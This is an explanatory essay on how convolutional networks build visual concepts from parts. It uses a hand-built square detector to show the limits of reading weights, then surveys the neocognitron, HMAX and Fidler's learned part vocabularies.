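# Hierarchical compositionality as a principle for interpreting convolutional networks

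## What it means to build a visual concept from parts

Hierarchical compositionality is the idea that a complex visual concept is made of simpler parts, which are themselves made of simpler parts, down to edges and spots of colour. A face has eyes and a nose, an eye has curved outlines and a dark disc, and an outline consists of short edges. Fidler, Boben and Leonardis, in *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Representations of Object Structure*, used the name for the principle behind their part-based vision system. The idea also offers an explanation of convolutional neural networks, the image-recognition programs that dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Another design, the transformer, has since taken over much of the field, but *Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, still describes convolutional networks as a cornerstone of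 it.

A convolutional network consists of layers of simple arithmetic, determined by numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of example images. The result is a working classifier made of many millions of numbers, with no explanation of what each one does. If the network has learned to build wholes from parts, some of these numbers should record which parts go into which wholes. A person might be able to look them up, depending on what a single weight does.

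### Template matching at every position

The basic operation compares a small patch of an image, written as a list of numbers *x*, with a template, a second list *v* of the same length. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The total is high when the patch has large values in the same places as the template. Tomasi (2021) illustrates this with sound in *Deep Convolutional Neural Nets*. His template is a recording of the start of a drumbeat, and once he has scaled all the clips to the same overall size, a similar clip scores about 0.999 and a dissimilar one 0.241. Among inputs of equal overall size, the one with the template's own pattern scores highest. Without scaling, a poor match in a high-contrast image can outscore a good match in a dim one.

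A unit in a network does two more things with the score. It adds a constant, the bias *b*, and then turns any negative result into zero, a step known as the rectified linear unit or ReLU:

$$y = \max(0,\; v \cdot x + b)$$

With a bias of −5, a score of 3 gives zero and a score of 9 gives 4. The bias with its sign reversed is therefore a threshold, below which the response is zero and above which it grows with the score. Individual weights can also be negative, in which case brightness at that spot lowers the score.

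A convolutional layer compares each of its small templates with every patch of the image, using the same weights at every position. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and a template 5 pixels square. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the template has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus a bias. It fits into the image in 28 × 28 positions, so sliding it across gives a 28 by 28 map of responses, which shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly. Six templates give six maps. Each map is a channel, and "unit" here means a channel together with its template (many papers say "neuron"). Sharing weights across positions greatly reduces the number of weights, and it suits images because an edge can appear anywhere.

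First-layer templates have the same format as image patches, so one can display them as small pictures. AlexNet, which won wide attention for convolutional networks in 2012, has 64 of these templates in the version that Li and colleagues show. Each is 11 pixels square, and many are recognisable as edges at some angle or as pairs of opposing colours.

Between convolutional layers there is often a pooling step, which has no weights. A common version divides each channel into blocks of 2 by 2 responses and keeps only the largest in each block. The result records that the feature occurred somewhere in the block but not exactly where, which is useful when the nose in one photograph is two pixels to the left of the nose in another.

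### Templates over features

Tomasi uses the example of recognising one's grandmother to explain why layers are stacked. A single template of her whole face would fail with every change of viewpoint, lighting or expression. Eyes, ears and wrinkles are easier to find one by one, and they can be broken down further into edges, corners, curved segments and small dark regions. This gives a hierarchy of patterns in which only the lowest are defined in terms of pixels.

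In the example of Li and colleagues, the six first-layer maps form the input to the second layer. A second-layer template has 5 × 5 × 6 = 150 weights, one for each of the six first-layer units at each of 25 positions. Each weight multiplies a first-layer output, not a pixel. A large positive weight means something like "a horizontal edge, two steps above the centre, counts in favour". Someone who does not know what the six first-layer units respond to therefore cannot interpret the 150 weights.

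*Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing* (2013) uses the example of a letter T, which has two parts, a horizontal bar and a vertical bar. If one first-layer unit responds to horizontal bars and another to vertical bars, a template for T has a positive weight on the horizontal-bar channel near the top of its window, a positive weight on the vertical-bar channel below that, and roughly zero elsewhere. Moving the horizontal bar's weight to the bottom produces a template for an upside-down T, which has the same parts in a different arrangement.

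It is tempting to skip the middle step by multiplying the two layers' weights together, which gives one larger template over pixels. These products are called expanded weights. If layers did nothing but multiply and add, the shortcut would be exact, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum (and nobody would gain anything by stacking layers). The ReLU spoils it. Let one first-layer unit have the template *v*, which matches an edge with its bright side on the left, and let another have −*v*, which matches the same edge with its bright side on the right. Both biases are zero. A second-layer unit adds the two responses with a weight of 1 each. Its expanded template is *v* − *v*, zero everywhere, apparently a detector of nothing. What the unit computes is

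$$\max(0, v \cdot x) + \max(0, -v \cdot x) = |v \cdot x|$$

and it responds to both edges. No single template over pixels could favour both of them over a blank patch, since whatever one edge adds to the score, the reversed edge takes away. Expanded weights can still be a helpful approximation, but here they miss everything the unit does.

Later units also depend on larger regions of the image. A second-layer unit depends on a 5 by 5 window of first-layer responses, each of which depends on 5 by 5 pixels, so 9 by 9 pixels affect it. Without pooling, *L* layers with windows *K* across cover a region 1 + *L*(*K* − 1) pixels wide. This width grows slowly with depth, and ten layers of 3 by 3 templates cover only 21 pixels. Pooling makes it grow faster, because after 2 by 2 pooling one step in the map corresponds to two steps in the layer below. With enough layers and pooling, a late unit can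 respond to something as large as a whole animal.

### All of the parts, or any of the variants

A unit can combine the same inputs with the same weights in two different ways, depending on its bias. In the T example, ignoring positions, suppose each bar unit responds with 1 when its bar is present and 0 when it is not, and the T unit gives each bar a weight of 1. With a bias of −1, the T unit responds with 1 to both bars together and 0 to a single bar, so it combines parts that must all be present. If the bias is raised to 0, either bar alone activates the unit, so it combines variants, any one of which is enough.

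Object recognition requires both conjunctions and disjunctions of features. A bicycle has a frame *and* wheels, and it may face left *or* right. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) describe convolutional layers as detecting local conjunctions of features and pooling layers as merging similar features into one. A convolutional unit can also merge variants if its bias lets any one of them activate it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe units that respond to a dog's head facing either way by combining input from separate units for the two directions.

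Real responses are not limited to 0 and 1. If the horizontal bar is crisp enough that its unit responds with 2, the T unit, with a bias of −1, responds whether or not there is a vertical bar. Whether a unit requires all its parts therefore depends on how large the responses below it get on actual images, and can't be determined from its weights and bias alone.

A related confusion can arise one level up, between part hierarchies and category hierarchies. A part hierarchy describes which parts make up which wholes, as wheels and windows make up a car. A category hierarchy describes which kinds fall under which, as beagles fall under dogs. A graph of a trained network with an arrow for each large positive weight may mix the two without labeling them. Wheel and window would point to car, and beagle and poodle would point to dog in the same way, even though a poodle is a kind of dog and not a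 part of one. Position is a useful clue for telling them apart, because wheels belong at the bottom of a car and windows near the top, whereas beagles and poodles can appear in the same place.

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) draws a stricter distinction, between a true part hierarchy and the feature hierarchy usually found in networks. In a true part hierarchy, the parts are themselves objects. A house has walls, a wall has windows, and each window is part of a particular wall. A convolutional channel for wheels, by contrast, marks where something wheel-like occurs. If two cars are parked bumper to bumper, that channel doesn't encode which of the four visible wheels belong to which car. So when people speak of parts in a convolutional network, they usually mean only that the response to the whole depends on responses to its parts in roughly the right places.

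### Three claims that people run together

LeCun and colleagues write that deep networks "exploit the property that many natural signals are compositional hierarchies". They are claiming both that images have part structure and that a trained network computes by combining parts. Researchers who study the insides of networks often add a third claim, that a person can read from the weights how the parts are combined. All three might be true of a given network, but none guarantees the next.

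Images clearly have part structure, but a network trained on them does not necessarily use it. Tomasi points out that two-layer networks can approximate practically any function as closely as one likes. In principle, then, a large enough bank of whole-image templates could produce the right labels without first detecting parts such as wheels or windows. This might require an astronomical number of weights, so efficiency is a good reason to expect deep networks to find parts, but it does not show what training actually finds.

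*Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example using an older type of network, in which every unit receives the whole image and no weights are shared. If the pixels of every picture in a collection of clothing photographs are shuffled in the same way and the network is retrained, its accuracy is unchanged, even though the pictures now look like static. Sneakers have parts, but the network classifies them just as well without any information about which pixels were neighbours. A convolutional network does use that information, because its templates cover neighbouring pixels, but it can still rely on fur texture and depend little on where the eyes are. Olah and colleagues acknowledge a sceptical literature that makes this point. *Teaching Compositionality to CNNs* (2017) adds a training objective to encourage compositional representations, which suggests that ordinary training does not reliably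 produce them.

The claim about networks is also trivially true in one sense, because every convolutional network forms its later features by combining earlier ones. It is informative only if the earlier features are parts of the object. For example, a car unit with a large weight on wheels fits the claim, but one with a large weight on asphalt does not, because asphalt is not part of a car, however well it predicts one.

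If a network does combine parts, it would be useful to read how from its weights. The weights are the same for every input, so the result would not depend on which test images someone chose. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares this to reading a program rather than observing a computation.

A weight connects two units, but the parts of a visual concept may not correspond to individual units. Olah and colleagues write that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", but only after understanding the features that the weights connect. In InceptionV1, the image classifier they study, one unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which makes it what they call polysemantic. If a unit with five unrelated meanings feeds another unit with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, most of them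 presumably accidental. They also describe superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over several units and so stores more features than it has units. Such a network could still combine wheels and windows into cars, but no individual weight would show it.

Even when a network's units are easy to interpret, someone has to decide which of their weights represent parts and which can be ignored. In the models of Fidler and colleagues, each composition points to a small number of constituents, whereas a network unit has weights on every type of feature in the layer below. *Towards Deep Compositional Networks* (2016) makes a similar criticism, that stacked weights can be regarded as compositions but lack explicit structure.

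Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, measured this difficulty in vision transformers rather than convolutional networks. They first approximated each network's computation with a sparse dictionary, a learned set of features of which only a few are active at once, which should separate most of the mixed meanings. For each of 50 object classes, they picked the ten earlier features with the strongest connections, fixed those at their average values, and measured how far accuracy fell. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, choosing features by weights alone reduced accuracy from 0.60 to 0.48. When they instead multiplied each weight by how often the two features were active together on real images, and chose by the product, accuracy fell to 0.22. The other two models they tested showed the same ordering. They attribute the difference to the many large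 weights that join features that rarely occur together, and so seldom affect the computation. The results are decent evidence that the weights hold real information about which features combine, but the better reading also needed a collection of images.

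## A square detector built by hand

In a trained network, many small weights and units with mixed meanings make it hard to see how parts combine. The square detector below avoids both problems and is small enough to check with pencil and paper. It is a constructed example, neither trained nor taken from a paper, and nearly all its weights are 0 or 1.

The images are black and white, with 1 for a white pixel and 0 for a black one. The target is a white square outline on a black background, five pixels on each side and 16 pixels in total. In (row, column) coordinates, the top left pixel of the outline is (0,0) and the bottom right is (4,4).

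### From pixels to bars, corners and a square

The first layer has two units, one for horizontal bars and one for vertical bars. Each adds up three neighbouring pixels, in a row or in a column, with a bias of −2:

$$h = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$$

Three white pixels give 1, and anything less gives 0. The second layer has four units, one for each kind of corner. The top-left corner unit adds a horizontal bar *h* that starts at the corner pixel and runs right to a vertical bar *v* that starts at the same pixel and runs down:

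$$c = \max(0,\; h + v - 1)$$

Each corner unit outputs 1 if both of its bars are present and 0 otherwise. The square unit adds the outputs of the four kinds of corner unit, each taken from its proper position, and a bias of −3. On the outline, all eight bar units respond, so all four corner units do too, and the square unit outputs 4 − 3 = 1. If any one of the 16 pixels is black, at least one corner unit outputs 0, and so does the square unit.

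The part hierarchy can be recovered from the weights, starting at the top. The square unit has a 5 × 5 window on four corner channels, so it has 100 weights, of which 96 are zero. The other four each connect to a different corner channel, at the position where that corner belongs. Only two of the top-left corner unit's 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 weights are nonzero, one on the horizontal-bar channel just right of the window's centre and one on the vertical-bar channel just below the centre. Each bar unit has three nonzero weights out of nine. So a square has four corners, a corner has two bars, and a bar has three pixels, and the positions of the nonzero weights give their arrangement. The biases show that every part is required. This inference holds here because no response can exceed 1, so a strong part can't make up for a missing one.

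### What negative weights are for

An all-white image also activates the square unit. It contains every bar and therefore every corner, so the output is 1, as it is for the outline. None of the weights is negative, so turning a black pixel white cannot lower the output. The detector tests only whether 16 particular pixels are white.

Bias towards bright areas is an old problem in template matching. Collins shows, in lecture slides for a computer vision course at Penn State, that a template's score on a uniform grey image is the grey value times the sum of the template's weights, so an image twice as bright scores twice as high. Girod (2013), in *Template Matching*, recommends removing the mean before matching to avoid this bias. If a template's weights add up to zero, a uniform image scores zero at any brightness.

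For the horizontal bar, one way to get there is to add a negative weight above and below the middle pixel:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1.5 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The template for the vertical bar is the same one turned on its side. On the outline, the pixels with negative weights are black, so each bar still scores 3 and responds with 1. On an all-white image, each bar scores 3 − 3 = 0, below the threshold of 2. A solid white square also scores too low, because the white pixels just inside its edge reduce each bar's score to 1.5.

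The negative weights count only against white pixels in the positions they cover. The detector still responds if the outline has a small plus sign in the middle, made of the centre pixel and its four neighbours, because the plus sign touches none of those positions. Someone who reads only the positive weights gets a correct list of parts but misses which white pixels would count against the square. The rest of the example returns to the simpler bars without negative weights.

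### Letting a corner move

Suppose someone draws the square with its top-left corner one pixel too far to the left. The upper half of the left side is then in column −1 and the lower half in column 0. The other three corners are intact, but the square unit outputs 3 − 3 = 0 because there is no top-left corner at the exact position it reads from.

A pooling step between the corners and the square fixes this. It replaces each corner response with the largest response for the same type of corner within one pixel in any direction. The displaced corner is one pixel from its usual place, so the pooled response at the usual place is 1 and the square unit responds again.

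However, each corner can now move independently of the others. An outline three pixels tall and seven wide has all four corners within one pixel of where they should be, so it passes as a square. Four L-shapes, each moved one pixel diagonally outwards, also pass, although they no longer touch. Pooling adds no weights and leaves the square unit's weights unchanged, so someone who looked only at the weights would think the corners had to be in exact positions.

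### The same square, made from sides

A second detector uses the same bars but no pooling. Its middle layer has a horizontal side and a vertical side instead of corners. Each side combines two bars in line that overlap by one pixel, with a bias of −1. The top side, for example, combines the bar on pixels (0,0) to (0,2) with the bar on (0,2) to (0,4). The square unit adds the top, bottom, left and right sides, with a bias of −3.

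One way to compare the two detectors is through their expanded weights, the products of successive layers' weights. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) usually obtain these by taking gradients through the network, which means computing how much the output changes per unit change in an earlier value. They skip each nonlinear step or replace it with the closest linear one. We can calculate a pixel's expanded weight by hand by multiplying the weights along each route from the pixel up to the square unit, then adding the products. Here every weight on a route is 1, so the expanded weight is the number of routes.

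In the corners version, pixel (0,0) has two routes, one through each bar of the top-left corner. Pixel (0,1) has one. Pixel (0,2) has two, since the top-left and top-right corners both have a bar that covers it. The full result is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2&1&2&1&2\\ 1&0&0&0&1\\ 2&0&0&0&2\\ 1&0&0&0&1\\ 2&1&2&1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sides version gives exactly the same table. It has the same eight bars, and each bar still has one route to the top.

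The two detectors also compute the same function, even though one first combines the bars into corners and the other into sides. Each outputs 1 when all eight bars are present and 0 otherwise. The middle layers are unnecessary, since a single unit with the table above as its template and a bias of −23 computes the same function. The full outline scores 24, and any missing pixel lowers the score by at least 1.

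The two detectors also agree on every grey image, where pixels take values between 0 and 1. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, use a logic in which statements can be partly true, with values from 0 to 1. "And" in this logic is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), which is exactly what a corner unit computes. The detectors agree because the order and the brackets do not matter, as with ordinary "and", and corners and sides are two ways to bracket the same eight bars. On a uniformly grey outline at 95% brightness, for example, all three versions give 0, so they are equally brittle. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that, apart from certain degenerate networks, two ReLU networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if the rules of this logic, suitably extended for fractional weights, turn one into the other. They classify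 the change of brackets as a deep symmetry, one that spans at least three layers.

A square detector built from corner detectors, one built from side detectors and one with no intermediate parts therefore give the same outputs. No set of test images could show which design a network uses. The weights show it immediately, which is perhaps the best argument for reading them.

Trained networks can be more ambiguous, even when all their internals are visible. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. For each of these, they found an average of 535.8 ways to interpret the units as logic gates that were consistent with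 the units' activity. Two inputs have only four combinations, plus the small amount of noise they added, so little could rule an interpretation out. The high counts are probably due as much to weak tests as to the network. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid sub-networks in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, so richer inputs alone don't remove the problem.

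### One missing part allowed

The two square detectors behave differently when the top bias changes from −3 to −2. The square unit then responds whenever at least three of its four parts are present. The expanded weights don't change, because they don't include the biases.

Deleting pixels (0,1) and (0,3), both on the top edge, breaks both bars of the top side. The sides version still responds because it loses only one side. The corners version does not respond, because the top two corners each lose a bar and only two corners remain intact. If (0,1) and (1,0), the two neighbours of the top-left pixel, are deleted instead, the corners version loses only one corner and responds. The sides version gives 0 because the top and left sides are both broken.

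| Deleted pixels | Score with expanded weights | Corners version | Sides version |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| (0,1) and (0,3) | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) and (1,0) | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,0) | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| (0,2) | 22 | 0 | 1 |

The expanded weights give all four damaged outlines the same score, so that score can't predict which detector responds to which image. The last two rows also count against reading a pixel's importance from the size of its expanded weight. Pixels (0,0) and (0,2) both have a weight of 2, but the corners version still responds without (0,0) and not without (0,2), while the sides version does the reverse.

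A different single template wouldn't help. Consider four damaged outlines, each with two black pixels:

- A lacks (0,1) and (1,0), which breaks only the top-left corner.
- B lacks (0,3) and (1,4), which breaks only the top-right corner.
- C lacks (0,1) and (0,3), which breaks both top corners.
- D lacks (1,0) and (1,4), which also breaks both top corners.

The corners version responds to A and B but not to C and D. The four pixels missing from A and B combined are the same four missing from C and D combined. Any template's scores for A and B therefore have the same sum as its scores for C and D, so no template can score both A and B above the threshold and both C and D at or below it.

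Multiplying out the weights preserves each pixel's total contribution but discards how the pixels are grouped. When the detector requires every part, this loses nothing because the grouping doesn't affect the output. But if the detector can still detect a square with a part missing, the grouping determines which kinds of damage it tolerates, and no single template could replace the middle layer.

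Expanded weights are still useful. In the example, they correctly show a square outline. Voss and colleagues use them to skip bottleneck layers, which compress many channels into a few and often have polysemantic units. The same researchers also found a case in a real network where the expanded weights cancel out and hide a strong connection.

### The size of a weight

In the square detector, a nonzero weight indicates that an input is part of the feature being detected. Real networks have few weights that are exactly zero, so people usually look at the largest ones. But the size of a single weight in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary.

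Multiplying the top-left corner unit's two incoming weights and its bias by 100 raises its response when both bars are present from 1 to 100 + 100 − 100 = 100. If its outgoing weight is then divided by 100, from 1 to 0.01, the square unit still receives 100 × 0.01 = 1. When a bar is missing, the corner unit gives 0 either way. The square unit therefore responds to every image as before, but someone who ranked its inputs by weight would now conclude that it has three important corners and a negligible one.

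Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026), in *Path-conditioned training*, state the general rule for a unit with incoming weight *v*, bias *w* and outgoing weight *u*. For any positive λ,

$$u\,\max(0, vx + w) = \frac{u}{\lambda}\,\max(0, \lambda v x + \lambda w)$$

because scaling a number by a positive factor before cutting off negatives is the same as scaling it afterwards.

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, tested how rescaling affects pruning in practice. They multiplied many channels of a trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network that classifies photographs, by 1, 128 or 4096 at random, with matching divisions in the next layer. They then removed the smallest 80% of the weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. It reached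 15.8% accuracy, compared with 66.5% for the same procedure without rescaling. Both runs started from networks that computed the same function, so the gap comes entirely from the change in which weights were smallest. When only 10% of the weights were removed, rescaling made almost no difference.

Weights therefore need normalising before they are compared. One way is to rescale every unit except the outputs so that its incoming weights have a total size of 1, as Gonon and colleagues do in part of their analysis. Another way is to multiply the weights along each route, because the factor of 100 then cancels: 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1. When Gonon and colleagues ranked weights by the routes that pass through them, the pruned network reached 66.0% with or without rescaling.

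Expanded weights are sums of these products, so rescaling does not affect them either, but the summing destroys the grouping. A list of the separate routes would also be unaffected by rescaling, and it would still show which corner each route goes through. The list has 24 entries for the square detector, excluding biases, but Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number of routes in ResNet-18 at around 10<sup>53</sup>.

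Comparing whole networks has the same problem. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) point out that rescaling or reordering units distorts a direct comparison of weights, while a comparison of behaviour misses any differences the test inputs don't reveal. With the top bias at −2, a test set of perfect squares and blank images would not distinguish corners from sides. The researchers trained a classifier of house-number digits to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in the image. Existing measures missed the change when given only ordinary images or only raw weights, but the researchers' own measure, computed from the weights, detected it. That measure requires networks that multiply signals together instead of using ReLUs, so it does not apply to an ordinary convolutional network.

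### When an interpretation is correct

The square detector has several plausible descriptions, and some are better than others. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a general standard. They separate a network's structure, meaning its components and how they connect, from the functions that those components compute. Someone can describe a component from its place in the structure or from its behaviour, and the two descriptions have to agree:

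$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!]$$

The double brackets map a component to the function it computes, *I<sub>C</sub>* maps that function to a description, and *I<sub>S</sub>* maps the component directly to a description. The condition also applies to components joined together, up to the whole network.

The structure of the first version of the square detector suggests "four corners in the right places, so a square". But the detector also responds to an all-white image, which is not a square, so this interpretation fails even though every part in it is real. One can either correct the description to "all 16 pixels of the outline are white, whatever the others are" or add the negative weights to the detector, which bring its behaviour closer to its name.

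Agreement alone is a weak requirement, since "a mathematical function" is a true description of any unit. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require the description to be detailed enough to reconstruct what each component does, up to a chosen tolerance. "A square unit combines four corners" is too vague, because it fits biases of −3 and −2 equally well. The requirement also rules out describing the corners version as a combination of four sides. With a bias of −3, that description predicts the output correctly for every image, but no unit in the middle layer computes a side.

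The person interpreting the network chooses how to measure reconstruction error. For ReLU networks, the measure should ignore scale, because otherwise a corner unit that responds with 100 would count as different from one that responds with 1.

Gauderis and colleagues prefer the interpretation with the shortest description among those that pass. Their worked example is a small classifier that labels animals and colours from 64 input features. A single table of weights takes 2,096 bits to describe, counting 8 bits per weight and 16 bits for each box or wire in the diagram. Splitting the table into separate components reduces this to 1,824 bits, and removing a connection that the colour output doesn't need reduces it to 1,744. In this example, the shortest description also separates the two tasks most cleanly.

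Counting all weights and biases, including the zeros, the corners version of the square detector has 197 numbers, the sides version 109 and the single template 26. With a top bias of −3, all three compute the same function, so the shortest description is the single template, which has no parts. Whether that is acceptable depends on a distinction Gauderis and colleagues draw between methods that must reproduce each component of the original network and methods that need only reproduce the whole. A method of the first kind has to keep the corners, while one of the second kind could replace them with the single template and be right about every image. With a top bias of −2, neither the sides version nor any single template computes the same function as the corners version, so neither can replace it.

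## Early vision models built from part templates

The square detector is easy to interpret because someone chose every weight. From 1980 onwards, researchers also built vision systems that had explicit parts but learned some of their parameters from images. They disagreed about what to learn and what to fix in advance, so a weight means something different in each system.

### The letter A in the neocognitron

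*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network that recognises written characters wherever they appear in an image. Layers of S-cells, which match templates, alternate with layers of C-cells, which pool the S-cells' responses. The letters stand for simple and complex cells, two kinds of neuron that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats. All the S-cells in a channel share one template, as in a modern convolutional layer. The network has three pairs of S and C layers, with 24 channels in each layer. The last layer has one cell per channel, so the network can distinguish at most 24 patterns.

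Fukushima explains the design by following a letter A through it. In the first S-layer, one channel responds to the pointed top, another to the point where the crossbar meets the left leg, and a third to the point where it meets the right leg. Each C-cell then collects responses from a small area of one channel. It responds strongly if at least one S-cell in that area does, so moving the letter slightly barely changes its response. In the next S-layer, a cell has strong weights on these three features in a triangular arrangement. It stops responding if they move too far out of place, or if its window contains features that an A lacks, such as extra line ends. By the last layer, the windows cover the whole image, and a single C-cell responds to an A in any position. Fukushima warns that a trained network need not form exactly these features.

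An S-cell turns negative results into zero, as a ReLU does, but its threshold rises with the amount of activity in its window. If *e* is the usual weighted sum of the inputs and *i* is the inhibition, the response is

$$y = r\,\max\left(0,\; \frac{1+e}{1+i} - 1\right)$$

The cell therefore responds only when *e* is greater than *i*. The inhibition is the root mean square of all the activity in the window, multiplied by a learned weight and by a factor that depends on the constant *r*. If we ignore its small initial weights, a cell that has learned a single pattern responds when the similarity between its input and that pattern, after scaling both to the same overall size, is above *r*/(1 + *r*). Fukushima set *r* to 4 in the first layer and 1.5 in the later ones, which gives thresholds of 0.8 and 0.6.

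This solves the problem of the all-white image, which wrongly activated the first version of the square detector. If all pixels count equally, the similarity between a three-pixel bar and an all-white 3 by 3 patch is 3/(√3 × √9), or about 0.58. A first-layer S-cell tuned to the bar would ignore the patch, even though its template has no negative weights, because the inhibition counts against any activity that the template doesn't account for.

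Learning changes only the weights into S-cells and uses no labels. For each image, S-cells from all channels compete with others that receive input from the same small area, and the one with the largest response wins. If a channel has several winners, only the strongest is kept. The network increases that cell's weights in proportion to its current inputs and makes the same change to every other cell in the channel. Weights never decrease, so each template is a running total of the patterns for which its channel won.

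Fukushima showed the network the digits 0 to 4, 20 times each and in random positions. After this training, each digit activated only its own C-cell in the final layer, even when he distorted the digit or added noise. The network also learned to distinguish X, Y, T and Z, which share strokes. It could learn all ten digits only when he carefully tuned the parameters and the way he presented the patterns. He suspected that 24 channels per layer were too few, but his computer didn't have the memory for more. The tests show that the mechanism can work on a few clean patterns, which are much simpler than photographs.

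### A paperclip in HMAX

HMAX, which Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio published in 1999, also alternates between matching and pooling, but it pools by taking the largest response. Their reason was clutter. If a pooling unit adds up its inputs, several poor matches can give the same total as one good match, and the total also grows with the size of the object. The largest response depends only on the best match. (Later researchers derived this kind of pooling from a probabilistic model of images.)

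Their test objects were bent paperclips, which Poggio and other colleagues had already used in experiments on monkeys. In the simplest version of HMAX, the first layer matches edges in four orientations and at many sizes. The next layer takes the largest response for each orientation over nearby positions and sizes. Further units each combine two orientations in the same place, which gives six possible pairs. After more pooling, ten numbers remain, four for single orientations and six for pairs. The final unit compares these with the ten stored numbers that the network produced for one view of one paperclip.

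The units for pairs do not multiply their inputs by weights and add them up. If the two orientations have responses *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub>, the unit computes

$$s = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(c_1 - 1)^2 + (c_2 - 1)^2\right]\right)$$

This is 1 when both responses are exactly 1, about 0.61 when one of them is 0, and about 0.37 when both are 0. The stored 1s are targets, so a response of 2 is as bad a match as a response of 0. In the T detector, by contrast, a very crisp horizontal bar could make up for a missing vertical one. The final unit works the same way, and its stored targets are the only numbers in HMAX that come from experience.

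Riesenhuber and Poggio built 21 final units, each from a single view of a different paperclip, and compared each unit's response to its own clip with its responses to 60 others. On average, a unit responded more strongly to its own clip over 31 degrees of rotation and a roughly fourfold range of sizes. When the image contained a second clip, the simplest version of the model recognised the right clip in only 40% of cases. A larger version, in which each middle unit combined four neighbouring edges, had 256 features and reached 90% when each final unit used the 40 features that its clip activated most.

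By the last step, HMAX has discarded the positions of its features. The final unit's weights give a list of features and their strengths, but not whether one feature is above another. The model is still sensitive to arrangement. When Riesenhuber and Poggio cut paperclip images into tiles and shuffled them, the responses fell steeply, because it is nearly impossible to shuffle an image without breaking some of the 256 features. However, a person could not reconstruct the arrangement from the top-level weights alone.

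It is also unclear how much the shapes in the middle layers matter. Thomure, Mitchell and Kenyon (2013) found that networks of this family performed well with simple, unlearned features that did not represent particular shapes. A model of this type can therefore recognise objects well without templates of recognisable parts.

### A vocabulary of frequent combinations

Later versions of HMAX used randomly chosen templates, sometimes several thousand. Fidler, Boben and Leonardis (2014), in *Learning a Hierarchical Compositional Shape Vocabulary for Multi-class Object Representation*, attribute the large number to the lack of statistical learning. Their system keeps only the combinations of parts that occur often.

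A part in this system consists of a central subpart and a list of other subparts, each with a usual position *μ* relative to the centre and an allowed spread *Σ* around it. In the notation of Fidler and colleagues, a part on layer *n* is

$$P^n = \left(P^{n-1}_{\text{central}},\; \{(P^{n-1}_j, \mu_j, \Sigma_j)\}_j\right)$$

The first layer is fixed and detects short edges at a few orientations. To learn the next layer, the system makes an empty map for every pair of part types. Each time a part of type *j* occurs near one of type *k*, the system adds a vote to their map at the position of *j* relative to *k*. If vertical edges often extend down from the left end of horizontal ones, votes cluster at that position, and the centre and width of the cluster become *μ* and *Σ*. The system then joins pairs that occur together into larger combinations and keeps the most frequent. The same procedure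 builds the layer above. Before each round of voting, the system ignores a part's neighbours if they consist largely of the same edges as the part, since otherwise two descriptions of one contour would look like a frequent combination.

The procedure learned 160 second-layer parts and 553 third-layer parts, including corners, curves and T-junctions, from 1,500 photographs. It learned almost the same second layer from about 50 images, and almost the same third layer from about 200. This is good evidence that the lower-layer parts reflect regularities of natural images in general rather than quirks of the collection.

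The system learns these two layers without labels. The higher layers need labels because large combinations are too rare in a mixed collection of images, so the system learns them from one category at a time, with a box around each object. In the 2014 version, whole objects appear on the sixth layer.

Fidler and colleagues also encountered the ambiguity between corners and sides, noting that a rectangle can consist of two pairs of parallel lines or four right angles. Their system can learn both descriptions and groups them as interchangeable because the resulting shapes are similar. A neural network has no labels showing which units are alternative descriptions of the same shape.

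A shared vocabulary should save work when there are many categories. Fukushima had already argued that the number of channels need not grow in step with the number of characters, because characters have features in common. Fidler, Boben and Leonardis (2009), in *Evaluating multi-class learning strategies in a hierarchical framework for object detection*, measured the savings. Their measure of sharing for a layer with a set of parts *V* is

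$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \frac{n_v - 1}{N - 1}$$

where *N* is the number of categories and *n<sub>v</sub>* is the number that use part *v*. The result is 0 if every category has its own parts and 1 if all of them use every part.

Cows and horses shared almost all of their lower-layer parts, and even cars and people shared some. With ten categories, the second and third layers hardly grew as categories were added, and the whole vocabulary took up half a megabyte. Learning all the categories at once gave the smallest vocabulary, but learning them one after another, reusing old parts where possible, was much faster and gave one nearly as small. *Towards Scalable Representations of Object Categories* (Fidler and Leonardis, 2007) describes a new category as needing only a few new parts in the higher layers. Parts learned on horses improved the detection of cows, but cars and people did best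 with separate training. With 50 categories, sharing made detection much faster, but still too slow to be practical.

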